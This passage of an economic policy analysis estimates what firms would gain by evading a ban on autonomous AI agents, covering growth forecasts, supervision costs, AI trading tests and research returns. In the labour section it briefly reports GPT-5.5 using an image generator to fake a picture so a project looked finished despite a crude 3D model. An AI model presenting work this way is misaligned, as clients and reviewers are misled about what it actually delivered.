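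The productivity formula gives the same answer whether AI assists or replaces the worker, but the GDP gain is larger when AI replaces the worker, because automated work needs more capital. In the substantial scenario, AI replaces the worker in three quarters of the work it does, and the paper's approximate formulas put the GDP gain at about 9%, close to the exact figure. If AI did the same work only as an assistant, the formulas would give about 5%. This suggests that a ban that allowed only tools would reduce the GDP gain in 2030 by about four percentage points. The loss could be larger, since the calculation assumes that AI saves as much each time a task is done when a person stays involved.

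For a ban that permits services, the more important feature of this model is its unit of work, which is a delimited task. In principle, services allowed under the ban could therefore produce all of the model's growth, even in the extreme scenario. The model cannot estimate what an agent would add by deciding which contracts to seek.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would be able to run a small online business with no employees as well as a skilled professional, which comes close to describing an autonomous agent. Nineteen per cent thought it already could, and 52% expected it to by 2030. The survey doesn't show whether such a business would earn more than one whose owner used AI services.

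Professional forecasters expect slower growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and members of the public, which ended in February 2026. The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, or by 3.5% if AI progressed rapidly by 2030. The faster path would make the economy about 25% larger by 2050. AI specialists expected 3.0% and 5.3%, a difference of 2.3 points, compared with 2.6 points between Sytsma's median growth rates.

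The economists' main reason for caution was that new technologies spread slowly. They pointed to electricity and personal computers, which took decades to affect productivity, and to shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about how fast AI would improve. Progress in AI alone may therefore not determine how much agents are worth.

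The scenarios can't be used to isolate the value of autonomy, because AI is both more autonomous and more capable in the faster ones. A ban would restrict only autonomy. In the slow scenario, AI mostly assists people, but it also completes half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an expert a day. In the rapid scenario, autonomous AI researchers finish years of work in months or days, and AI can write a prize-worthy book and negotiate its contract.

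Older estimates cover an even wider range. According to Karger and colleagues, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, because most of the tasks it can affect are low in value or hard to automate reliably. They report that the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it.

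Specialists don't agree on what these forecasts imply. Korinek and colleagues place a Penn Wharton forecast alongside their substantial scenario, in which GDP is 8.3% higher by 2030, but the Penn Wharton figure that Karger and colleagues give would fit better with the modest scenario. The two papers may use different Penn Wharton publications.

Models in which AI can eventually do all human work are at the high end of the forecasts. Korinek and Suh published one in 2024, and Sytsma adopted its assumption that AI can fully replace human labour. Karger and colleagues describe a related model in which Korinek found that growth could exceed 18% a year while wages collapsed. GATE, a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, links investment in AI to automation and growth. Korinek and colleagues put it in the same class as their own extreme scenario.

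| Forecast | Figure | Horizon | Does it separate agents from services? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sytsma | Agent World's output is 3.55 times Tool World's on average, or about 1.65 times at median growth rates | 2045 | No, it compares agents with tools |
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points a year added to productivity growth | About a decade | No |
| Penn Wharton | GDP 1.5% higher, then 3.7% higher | 2035, then 2075 | No |
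| OECD | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year added to labour productivity growth | Ten years | No |
| Korinek and Suh | Growth accelerates (over 18% a year in Korinek's related model) | After AGI | No |
| Epoch AI's GATE | Comparable with the extreme scenario in the next row | Varies by scenario | No |
| Korinek and colleagues | GDP 1.6%, 8.3% or 32.4% above its path without AI | 2030 | No, but it separates assistance from automation |
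| Karger and colleagues | Economists expect growth of 2.5% a year, or 3.5% with rapid AI progress | 2045–2049 | No, autonomy and ability change together |

These forecasts are mainly relevant to whether a state would abandon the ban. Agent World's fastest growth occurs in runs with vast numbers of agents, which require enormous spending on hardware every year. A state could withdraw from an international ban, build the hardware openly and keep much of the extra growth within its borders. Sytsma didn't model competition between countries, but he notes that a country that adopted agents could grow far faster than one that refused them.

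Much of the pressure to withdraw might come from investors. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, capital income in 2030 is 81% higher than it would have been without AI, while total labour income is almost unchanged.

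## Labour: the saving from removing human supervision

A firm deciding whether to break the ban would want to know the agent value gap on the jobs it does, and would have little use for a growth model.

### The gap on a single task

Suppose a bounded service and an autonomous agent can both complete a task worth B to the firm. Let k be the cost of computing, m the cost of supervision (including any delay), p the chance of a serious mistake and L the loss from one. Then:

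net value = B − k − m − p × L

If nobody supervises the agent, its advantage over the service is:

gap per task = m(service) − [p(agent) − p(service)] × L − [k(agent) − k(service)]

In words, the gap is the supervision cost saved, minus the extra expected loss from unchecked errors, minus the extra computing. The value of the task itself cancels out because both systems finish it. The figures in this example are invented:

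| | Bounded service | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the finished task | $480 | $480 |
| Computing | $10 | $15 |
| Supervision | $60 | $0 |
| Expected loss from mistakes costing $1,000 each | $20 (2% chance) | $30 (3% chance) |
| Net value | $390 | $435 |

The task would take a person eight hours at $60 an hour, and supervising the service takes one hour. Overall, the unsupervised agent costs $45 less than the supervised service. This saving disappears if the agent's error rate reaches 7.5%, or if each mistake costs $5,500. At $10,000 per mistake, the service costs $45 less than the agent. An evader would probably have to bear such losses alone, since few insurers would knowingly cover an illegal agent.

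Even the $45 gap assumes that the firm must pay for the full hour of supervision. A ban that classifies systems by who chooses their tasks doesn't require anyone to check the results. Suppose that $20 of the $60 pays for writing the instructions and $40 for checking the work. If the check only lowers the error rate from 3% to 2%, it prevents an average loss of $10, so a firm free to drop it would do so. The service would then be worth $420, leaving a gap of $15. If a check is worth its cost, an evader would want to keep it too, so checking widens the gap mainly where a law or a customer requires it. Otherwise, the agent saves only the work of choosing and describing each task.

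### One person's attention

Supervision also limits how many tasks one person can run. At an hour per task, a supervisor working a 40-hour week can handle 40 tasks, worth $15,600 to the firm. An unsupervised agent could do 100 tasks in that week, worth $43,500, if there were enough customers and computing. But the firm could also hire more supervisors at $60 an hour and make $39,000 from 100 supervised tasks. Removing supervision would then add only $4,500, or $45 per task. The limit matters most when the work needs one particular person's judgement, or when suitable supervisors are scarce.

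Anthropic found signs of such a limit among its own staff. According to Inc. Russia (2026), the company's study found that agents spent 80% of the time in sessions with its model Claude waiting for a person to reply. In March, agents worked more total hours than people for the first time, and by August the ratio was six to one. Managing agents accounted for 22% of interactive sessions, up from 10%. Even a non-technical employee would have needed half the working day to read everything their agents produced.

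By Amdahl's law, removing all the waiting could make a session up to five times as fast. The gain in total output would probably be smaller, because a waiting agent costs little and its owner may be answering another agent in the meantime. The study also doesn't separate waiting for new instructions, which only an autonomous agent could do without, from waiting for approval that a legal service could skip.

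### What supervision costs in practice

For some routine work, supervision costs more than computing. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable cost of an AI system that handles a bank's customer service. Tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for computing, make up another 20% to 25%. McKinsey sells advice on adopting such systems, and these figures come from its own analysis.

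Its example of opening a bank account suggests that most of the saving would be available legally. The work involves five to seven AI systems and two to four teams of human supervisors. The cost per customer falls from about $50–150 to about $10–30, a saving of $40 to $120 with the supervisors still in place. If oversight were three quarters of the remaining cost, as in the customer service case, removing it would save at most another $7.50 to $22.50. A supervised service would therefore achieve at least 84% of the possible saving, even before counting losses from unchecked mistakes.

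A small saving per customer can become large at high volume. McKinsey puts the cost of signing up 2,500 customers a year with a conversational system at $10,000 to $15,000, and says that doubling the number adds about $5,000. Each extra customer therefore costs about $2, of which human oversight might be $1.50. Removing that oversight would save a bank with 5,000 new customers a year $7,500, hardly enough to justify breaking the law, but would save a bank with a million new customers $1.5 million.

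The proportions can be very different in software and research. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher spent $2,400 a day on coding agents in October 2026, up from $1,500 in September. At the prices in the invented example, $2,400 would buy 40 hours of supervision. If an autonomous agent needed even slightly more computing than a service for the same work, the extra cost could cancel much of the saving in human time.

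The cost of checking also depends on how the parts of a job fit together. *When should we let an autonomous AI agent do the work?* (Liebau, 2026) gives the example of a trip in which every booking is correct but the flight lands after the last train. Someone has to check the bookings in combination as well as one by one. Five bookings can form 26 combinations of two or more, and ten can form 1,013. Most of those combinations cannot clash, so the work of checking grows more slowly than their number. A long job made of independent parts may be cheaper to check than a short job whose parts all interact.

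Liebau concludes that automation pays only for a middle range of tasks, because very small tasks aren't worth the payment fees and tightly connected ones cost too much to verify. He adds that AI companies sell their systems below cost, which makes both the work and the automated checking look cheaper than they are. In the example above, tripling the price of computing would reduce the gap from $45 to $35.

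### How often unsupervised work succeeds

Whether an evader gains anything depends heavily on the agent's error rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes "time horizons" that can be used to estimate this rate. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. In May 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

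Completing a task half the time is far below what an unsupervised worker needs. If the risk of failure is the same in every hour of work, a system that takes t hours' worth of work and has a 50% horizon of T hours succeeds with probability:

P(success) = 0.5^(t/T)

With T at 16 hours, the system would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours. It would reach 97%, the success rate of the agent in the invented example, only on tasks of about 40 minutes. To do eight-hour tasks that reliably, it would need a 50% horizon of about 180 hours. To do them at the break-even error rate of 7.5%, it would still need a horizon of about 70 hours. This test is harsh because it counts every failure, including the many that are obvious and require only another attempt, while the example counts only mistakes that do damage.

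Agents do worse in real workplaces than on the tests. According to TechRadar, OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing software to run and serve models. OpenAI's researchers often had to supervise them closely because work that looked finished contained mistakes.

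Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such figures as evidence that METR's horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He argues that tests favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. He also says that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. The two measures aren't quite comparable, though, because a researcher may step in when the agent would have succeeded alone. Such interventions would make OpenAI's figures understate ability, but the figures still show how much supervision people choose to provide.

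*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests a wider range of work, using 240 freelance projects that include animations, floor plans and data analysis. The projects took professionals 28.9 hours and cost $632.60 on average, with medians of 11.5 hours and $200. Each AI system receives the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

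The best system passed on 2.5% of projects when the index appeared. By July 2026 the leader, Anthropic's Fable 5, had reached 15.8%, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the computing budget as up to $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8, which passed on 8.3%. If every attempt used its full budget, each acceptable result would cost about $950 with Fable 5 and $600 with Opus 4.8. Someone would still have to find the acceptable results among the failures, so for this mix of work, supervision is worth far more than it costs.

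AI cannot yet check work reliably. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an automated judge until it matched human verdicts on older models, then tried it on newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human reviewers, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, but its three-dimensional model was crude. A client who looked only at the picture would have missed the problem. However, the Center found that results improved when a second AI criticised the work and the first revised it, so automated checking can help even when it can't replace a person.

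The index also casts doubt on the formula for time horizons. Success did not fall as projects got longer. The models could take minutes to produce some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music that a professional would finish quickly. An evader would therefore need to know the error rate for each kind of work, because the length of a project would not predict it well.

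Performance is better on narrower office tasks. Mazeika and colleagues describe AI as close to human parity on GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web research and administration. On a newer version with longer assignments, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI also said that the new model answered 62.5% of questions in a test of financial analysis correctly on all five attempts. That measure is more useful for judging whether a system can work unsupervised, because it excludes questions that the system gets right only some of the time.

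Epoch AI, which published the GATE growth model, has tested AI models on its own work. In one trial, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best averaged 65% on the marking scheme (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The scheme gave partial credit, so this score doesn't mean that 65% of the work was ready to use. In a later trial, none of six models, including those two, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

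These tests mostly measure bounded services. A freelance project has a brief and ends with a delivery, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out work that requires talking to clients or waiting months to see results. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that the tasks in the index, GDPval and a third test are so well defined and self-contained that high scores would not show that AI could automate a whole profession. Higher scores would mean that lawful services are worth more, but would not show what a system could earn by choosing its own projects.

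### From activity to output

Companies that use AI heavily report large increases in activity. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic's engineers made five times as many commits, or saved sets of code changes, after six months. But average time in meetings rose by 20% over a year, and by 16% among technical staff. Hiring explains part of the increase, but people also needed more time to agree on what to do while agents took over routine work. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's researchers could test experimental tools in one day instead of several. Other measures of research activity at OpenAI also rose, but they do not establish that science is advancing faster.

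These figures would be a poor estimate of the agent value gap even if every extra commit were valuable. At both companies, people still choose much of the work and intervene when it goes wrong, so a ban that permits services would allow much of the gain. There is also little sign in the freelance market that human work disappears wherever AI is adopted. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. This doesn't show that AI made any given project more expensive, because clients may be using AI for bigger projects.

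### Partial and full automation

Businesses can also choose how much of a task to automate. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, model this choice for computer vision, in which AI identifies what is in an image. In a simplified form, the cost of a task is:

cost = W × (1 − δ × r) + κ(a)

W is what the firm would pay people to do the whole task, δ is the share of their time that AI could in principle take over, and r is the fraction of that share it actually takes over. The cost of building and running a system with accuracy a is κ. Greater accuracy saves labour by raising r, but it also raises κ, and each further improvement costs more than the last. The firm should stop improving accuracy when the next improvement would cost more than the labour it saves. Full automation is cheapest if the firm reaches r = 1 before that point; otherwise, people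 should keep part of the work.

In the model, a small system that chooses between two categories saves 80.4% of the labour it could replace. A system with 20 times as many parameters, trained on four times as much data for five times as many steps, saves 91.1%. With 500 categories, the small system saves 35.1% and the larger one 75.1%. Tasks with few categories, such as simple inspection, therefore suit automation much better than tasks with many, such as identifying animal species.

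Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 visual tasks in the American economy, using a survey of 3,778 people on how accurately workers perform them. If every firm has to develop its own systems, automation is worthwhile for 10.8% of the pay that workers receive for the visual part of these tasks. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 points of that and full automation for 2.4. If one system can serve every user in the economy, the total rises to 99.6%, of which 95.8 points are full automation.

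Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often cheapest in the long run. Their results support this when each firm pays for its own system, but not when all firms share the cost. Sharing the cost would favour legal services over illicit agents, because a legal supplier can advertise to the whole market while an illegal one has to hide from much of it. Legal suppliers' advantage would be smaller if an evader could cheaply turn an existing general model into an agent.

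Where people still do part of the work, automating the rest may save little. When firms in the same industry group share a system, those that automate only part of their visual work hand over an average of 93.4% of it. Automating the rest would save at most the other 6.6%, before the cost of a more accurate system. But the model covers only vision, and even with one system for the whole economy, the labour saved is worth less than 4% of all American pay. A system that fully automates suitcase inspection is also still a bounded service, so none of this saving requires breaking the ban.

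Other work that Li and colleagues review suggests how firms can reduce supervision without eliminating it. Agarwal and colleagues found that people and AI do best when the AI handles the cases it is confident about and people handle the rest. Once a firm divides the work this way, showing people the AI's predictions adds little. McKinsey's expectation that experts would review only 10% to 20% of cases in bank onboarding fits this approach. As firms get better at deciding which cases need a person, the legal service becomes cheaper and the gap narrows.

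How much human involvement people prefer varies by task. In a study by Shao and colleagues, cited by Li and colleagues, about 46% of tasks fell into a group suited to automation, and a similar share into groups where some human involvement was preferable. Unger and Narayanan argue in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* that researchers have put too much effort into replacing people and too little into AI that works with them. If they are right, supervision is expensive partly because developers have neglected it, and a ban on agents would give developers a reason to make it cheaper.

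### Which work has a large gap

The size of the gap depends on how often someone must give new instructions, whether the law requires checks, and what mistakes cost:

| Kind of work | Likely gap | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting baggage images, settling insurance claims | Small | One set of instructions covers many cases |
| Opening bank accounts where the law requires human review | Small per customer, larger in total | An evader could skip the review |
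| Animation, product design and similar freelance projects | Negative at current success rates | Most unsupervised results are unacceptable |
| Work in which a mistake is rare but very expensive | Negative | A check prevents more loss than it costs |
| Running an online shop or a stream of advertising campaigns | Potentially large | Each result changes what to do next, so instructions never stop |

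In the last of these cases, the cost of hiring a person limits what an evader can save. Someone who spent 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, instructing services at $60 an hour would cost $120,000. If that person could keep an online shop running as well as an agent could, removing supervision would be worth at most $120,000. The shop owner's gap in the earlier example was $0.7 million, so at least $580,000 would have to come from something other than wages, such as better decisions or the sales lost while the services waited for instructions.

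## Trading: private profit from acting without a human

Better decisions and the ability to act without waiting for instructions seem to be worth most in trading. Prices can change faster than a person can read them, as in Gwern's example of high-frequency trading. Results are measured in money, so the owner of a trading system can see its profits and losses at once. The profit from a mispriced share goes to whoever trades first, and a trader doesn't need customers, who might ask how the work was done.

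### Races for speed

Latency arbitrage is the purest contest of this kind. Suppose the price of a share index jumps in Chicago. For an instant, traders elsewhere are still offering related shares at the old price, and fast firms race to buy them before the sellers can cancel. The winner's profit is a rent, because every firm sees the same public information and the price would have adjusted a moment later anyway.

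Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, measured these races on the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary market data leave out failed attempts to trade, so they don't show who lost. Britain's financial regulator obtained the exchange's complete message records for the 350 largest listed companies over nine weeks in 2015. The records contain about 2.2 billion messages, with times accurate to a microsecond (a millionth of a second). The researchers counted a race when at least two participants almost simultaneously tried to take or cancel offers in the same share at the same price, and some succeeded while others failed. To value each race, they compared its price with the market price shortly afterwards.

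The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies, had 537 races a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares, but the average race was worth only about £2. Total race profits were 42 pence for every £10,000 traded.

Applying similar rates to stock markets worldwide gives a prize of about $5 billion a year, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion depending on how one defines a race. The estimate excludes bonds, currencies and futures, and does not adjust for differences between London and other exchanges. Six firms won 82% of the London races. If six firms took the same share of the global prize, they would average nearly $700 million a year each, before equipment costs.

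Earning this money doesn't require a general agent. A large language model takes far longer than 10 microseconds to produce a word, so the programs that race have to be simple, and firms build some of them into hardware. A services world could license such programs as services with preset limits. An illegal agent might design a faster program, but so might a research service that the ban allows. Governments could also reduce the profit from racing by changing the rules of exchanges. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating latency arbitrage, for example by processing orders in frequent batches instead of one at a time, would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%.

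### What a general agent would have to add

If fast algorithms are legal, the agent value gap in trading is whatever a general agent adds by finding new strategies, interpreting news and moving money between markets. A ban might permit some of that too. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) describes 3,505 agents that chose their own trades with users' real cryptocurrency for 21 days, in a fixed market and within limits their users set. A ban that classifies systems by who chooses their tasks would probably treat these agents as bounded services.

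Several tests have measured how well language models trade. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tests six small and mid-size models on the American stock market during the crash and rebound of 2020, the decline of 2022 and the rise of 2026. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two fleets of cryptocurrency agents built by the authors' own laboratory, the first of which traded in the 21-day experiment. Alpha Arena, a contest run by the start-up Nof1, gives each model $10,000 to trade. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* covers its first season, and Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* covers a later one.

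| Test | Money and fees | Length | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, 2026 period | $100,000 simulated, at least 0.05% per trade | 217 trading days | A fund tracking the S&P 500 share index rose 12.1% | The best model gained 8.1% on average |
| Barton and colleagues, first fleet | Users' own cryptocurrency, 2.3% per trade | 21 days | Breaking even | 16.2% of accounts made a profit |
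| Barton and colleagues, second fleet | Mostly $10,000 simulated, about 0.05% to 0.15% per trade | 69 days | 53% of retail traders' accounts were ahead over one week | 15% of agents were ahead over the same week |
| Alpha Arena, cryptocurrency | $10,000 per model | About two weeks | Breaking even | Two of six models made a profit |
| Alpha Arena, US technology shares | $10,000 per model in each of four contests | Two weeks | Breaking even | Six of 32 results were profitable |

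Fees don't explain all the losses. The second fleet would have lost $148,000 without fees, compared with $217,000 at a standard fee. The comparison with retail traders may be harsh, though, because Barton and colleagues drew their sample from the exchange's leaderboard.

When many models enter a trading contest, at least one will usually make money. Business Standard cites a count of 11 trading contests in which at least one model made money every time, but the median model did so only twice. According to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*, Grok 4.20 was profitable in all four contests on technology shares. The other seven models therefore had two profitable results between them in 28 attempts. Grok's four profitable results apparently came in the same two weeks, so they are closer to one good run than to four separate ones.

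Even a long profitable run may owe nothing to skill. To separate the two, Wang fits an equation to each run's daily returns:

R = b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + b₄ × momentum + alpha

R is the return above that of short-term government debt. Each b measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the whole market, or with small companies, growth companies or recent winners. Alpha is the remaining return, which may reflect skill. In 2022 the market fund lost 18.6%, so a portfolio held half in cash would have lost about half as much without any good decisions. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The average was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. A single run is too noisy to reveal a modest advantage, but the average across runs makes one unlikely.

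Reading the news did not help either. When Wang removed the headlines from two models' instructions, their returns changed by 0.3 percentage points, well within the margin of error. A simple trend-following rule beat every agent in 2020 and 2026. In the second cryptocurrency fleet, 43% of positions were at least 3% ahead at some point within a day, yet nearly half of those closed at a loss. Preset points for taking profits and cutting losses would have added 0.39% per position, and a bounded service can apply such a rule. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) reports that during 50 days of live trading, strong performance in one market did not carry over to others.

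Some results are more favourable. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that agents in live markets often beat a buy-and-hold strategy, although one agent's return on Tesla shares ranged from −39% to 22% depending on the model behind it. In *StockBench* (2025), most models struggled to beat buy-and-hold over several months. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) describes a test on Chinese shares in which one model gained 85.3% while the index gained 36.9%. Wang cites a separate benchmark of Chinese shares that attributes most of the agents' earnings to exposure to the market and to investment styles.

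In simulations, JPMorgan's agents beat a conventional mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026). Such simulations can mislead, ThinkAdvisor (2026) explains, because a model asked how it would have traded in March 2020 has already been trained on data showing what happened. Small timing errors can also distort the results. Wang tested a rule that traded on company announcements, which seemed to earn 0.32% per trade when he matched headlines to prices by date but lost 0.07% when it could act only after publication.

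Trading agents' successes don't always show the value of autonomy. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026) describes an engineer who repeatedly overrode his agent's cautious choices. The agent made about 7% in 30 days with simulated money, while the S&P 500 rose about 4.5%.

All this evidence probably understates what the best agents could earn. Wang left out the largest models, and a firm with a profitable agent would have good reason to keep it secret. However, Barton and colleagues gave frontier models 416 recorded trading situations and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. The tests also fix the market, the tools or both, so they can't show what an agent would earn if it could use the money freely.

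### Why the prize is limited

Much of a trader's gain is somebody else's loss. If news raises the value of a share from $10.00 to $10.10, whoever buys it first at the old price makes 10 cents and the seller misses out on 10 cents. Prices that reflect news sooner can help investors put money to better use, but a few microseconds are unlikely to make a difference. The profit available to agents therefore depends on how much other traders can lose, and those who keep losing may leave or buy their own agents.

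Opportunities also disappear as traders act on them. Wang found that within about an hour of news about a company's earnings or prospects, its share price had moved 0.40% in the expected direction. The profit a trader could make after that was too small to distinguish from zero. Agents built on the same model may also make the same trade at the same time. In the first cryptocurrency fleet, where all the agents used one model, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour.

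Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) note in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* that when agents trade from public cryptocurrency wallets, others can also anticipate their trades and get in first. They studied 11 investment funds associated with AI agents. The funds had over $30 million in unrealised gains, while people who bought the associated tokens had lost $191.7 million overall. The top 1% of wallets took 81.4% of the gains that token buyers made. Much of the money thus came from speculation on the agents' popularity, which someone hiding an illegal agent could hardly exploit.

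Finally, each strategy can absorb only so much money, because large orders move the price against the trader. Wang's test includes a charge for this:

cost per dollar traded = daily volatility × √(order size / daily trading volume)

Suppose a share has a daily volatility of 2% and a trading volume of $100 million a day, and a strategy earns 0.5% per trade before this cost. Ignoring the cost of closing the position, these invented figures give:

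| Order size | Cost of moving the price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.20% | $3,000 |
| $2.8 million | 0.33% | $4,630 |
| $4 million | 0.40% | $4,000 |
| $6.25 million | 0.50% | $0 |

Profit falls as an order grows beyond about $2.8 million. A general agent could look for more strategies, but each would also have a limit.

### One evader or many

In the theory behind the London study, N equally fast firms can each expect 1/N of the prize. Suppose ten firms compete for trading profits of $100 million a year. A banned agent costs $5 million a year to run and beats every legal service, and firms that use one share the prize equally. The gain to a firm from joining them depends on how many have already done so:

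| Other firms using agents | Firm's profit if it complies | Firm's profit if it evades | Gain from evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $95 million | $85 million |
| 1 | $0 | $45 million | $45 million |
| 4 | $0 | $15 million | $15 million |
| 9 | $0 | $5 million | $5 million |

If all ten firms evade the ban, each earns half what it would have earned if all had complied, and together they spend $50 million a year on agents without enlarging the prize. Yet each firm does better by evading, whatever the others do. The first firm to evade gains the most, because all the others are still complying.

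These figures depend on the agent winning every time. If a lone evader won only half the prize, it would gain $35 million. If its agent did no better than the legal services, as most of the trading tests suggest, the firm would lose the $5 million.

### Buying and negotiating

AI agents can also buy and sell ordinary goods for people. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents could greatly reduce transaction costs, such as the work of learning prices, negotiating terms and monitoring contracts. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that these costs help determine how people organise firms.

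Only part of the saving adds to society's wealth. Suppose a car buyer would spend ten hours searching, at $30 an hour. An agent does the search for $20 and also negotiates $500 off the price. The $280 saved on searching is a gain to society, but the $500 is a transfer from the seller to the buyer. If the seller also uses an agent, the buyer may lose the discount but still saves the time. A better match between buyer and car would also be a gain to society.

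Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to reduce the rents that firms earn from customers' mistakes, such as choosing the wrong phone contract. They also describe ways agents could waste resources. Job seekers might flood employers with applications, and sellers might make prices harder to compare. Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect on welfare open.

A services world could keep most of these savings. Buying a car or negotiating a lease ends when the parties sign, so it can be a bounded task even if it takes months. A dealer who buys and resells continuously would lose more without an autonomous agent, although part of the extra profit from using one would come from paying sellers less and charging buyers more.

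## Research: large gains that mostly reach other people

A useful discovery can raise output for decades, but unlike in trading, most of the benefit tends to go to other people, such as customers, imitators and later researchers. The temptation to use an illicit research agent therefore depends on the total value of its extra discoveries and how much of that value the discoverer keeps.

### What research is worth to everybody

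Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimate the total benefit for the United States without tracing individual inventions. They imagine that the country stops all research for a year and then resumes exactly the same projects. It saves a year's spending, but it reaches every later level of productivity a year late. Comparing the loss with the saving gives:

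benefit per dollar = (g / r) / s

Here g is the yearly growth of income per person, r is the discount rate and s is the share of GDP that goes to research and development (R&D). With g at 1.8%, r at 5% and s at 2.7%, each dollar of R&D brings benefits with a present value of $13.30. This figure accounts for failed projects, because their costs are part of total spending. It leaves out profits that one firm takes from another, because they don't raise GDP.

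The figure changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| Baseline | $13.30 |
| Benefits arrive 10 years late | $8.10 |
| Benefits arrive 20 years late | $4.90 |
| Private investment in new equipment and buildings counts as a cost of using new ideas | $5.30 |
| All growth in capital per worker counts as a cost | $4.00 |
| Official statistics overstate inflation by 1.1 points a year, and so understate growth | $21.50 |

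Jones and Summers consider $5 a conservative average, and think that allowing for health benefits or errors in measuring inflation could easily raise it to $10 or even $20. An additional dollar could earn less than the average dollar, but they still expect it to earn a high return, partly because investors are bad at telling good projects from bad ones in advance. At one prominent venture capital firm, the partners' initial scores for start-ups barely predicted later returns.

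### What the discoverer keeps

In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators had captured about 2.2% of the value of their innovations, and that most of the rest had gone to consumers. He compared productivity growth in American non-farm business from 1948 to 2001 with the profits that firms made above a normal return on their investment. At that rate, if a dollar of research brings society $5, the firm on average recovers its dollar with a normal return and makes about 11 cents more.

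An invented example turns a social gain into a private one. A company uses legal research services to make discoveries worth $80 million a year to society. An autonomous agent with the same budget would make discoveries worth $100 million, so society would gain an extra $20 million. The company's own gain depends on its share:

| Share the company keeps | Private gain from evasion |
|---|---|
| 2.2%, Nordhaus's average | $0.44 million |
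| 20%, perhaps with a strong patent | $4 million |
| 90%, perhaps with a secret method used only in-house | $18 million |

At Nordhaus's average, a one-in-ten chance of a $4.4 million fine would cancel the gain. The company would also risk punishment immediately but wait years for the reward. Jones and Summers put the usual delay between a firm's R&D and its peak sales at three to six years, and the delay for basic research at about 20 years. At a discount rate of 10%, a dollar that arrives in 20 years is worth about 15 cents today.

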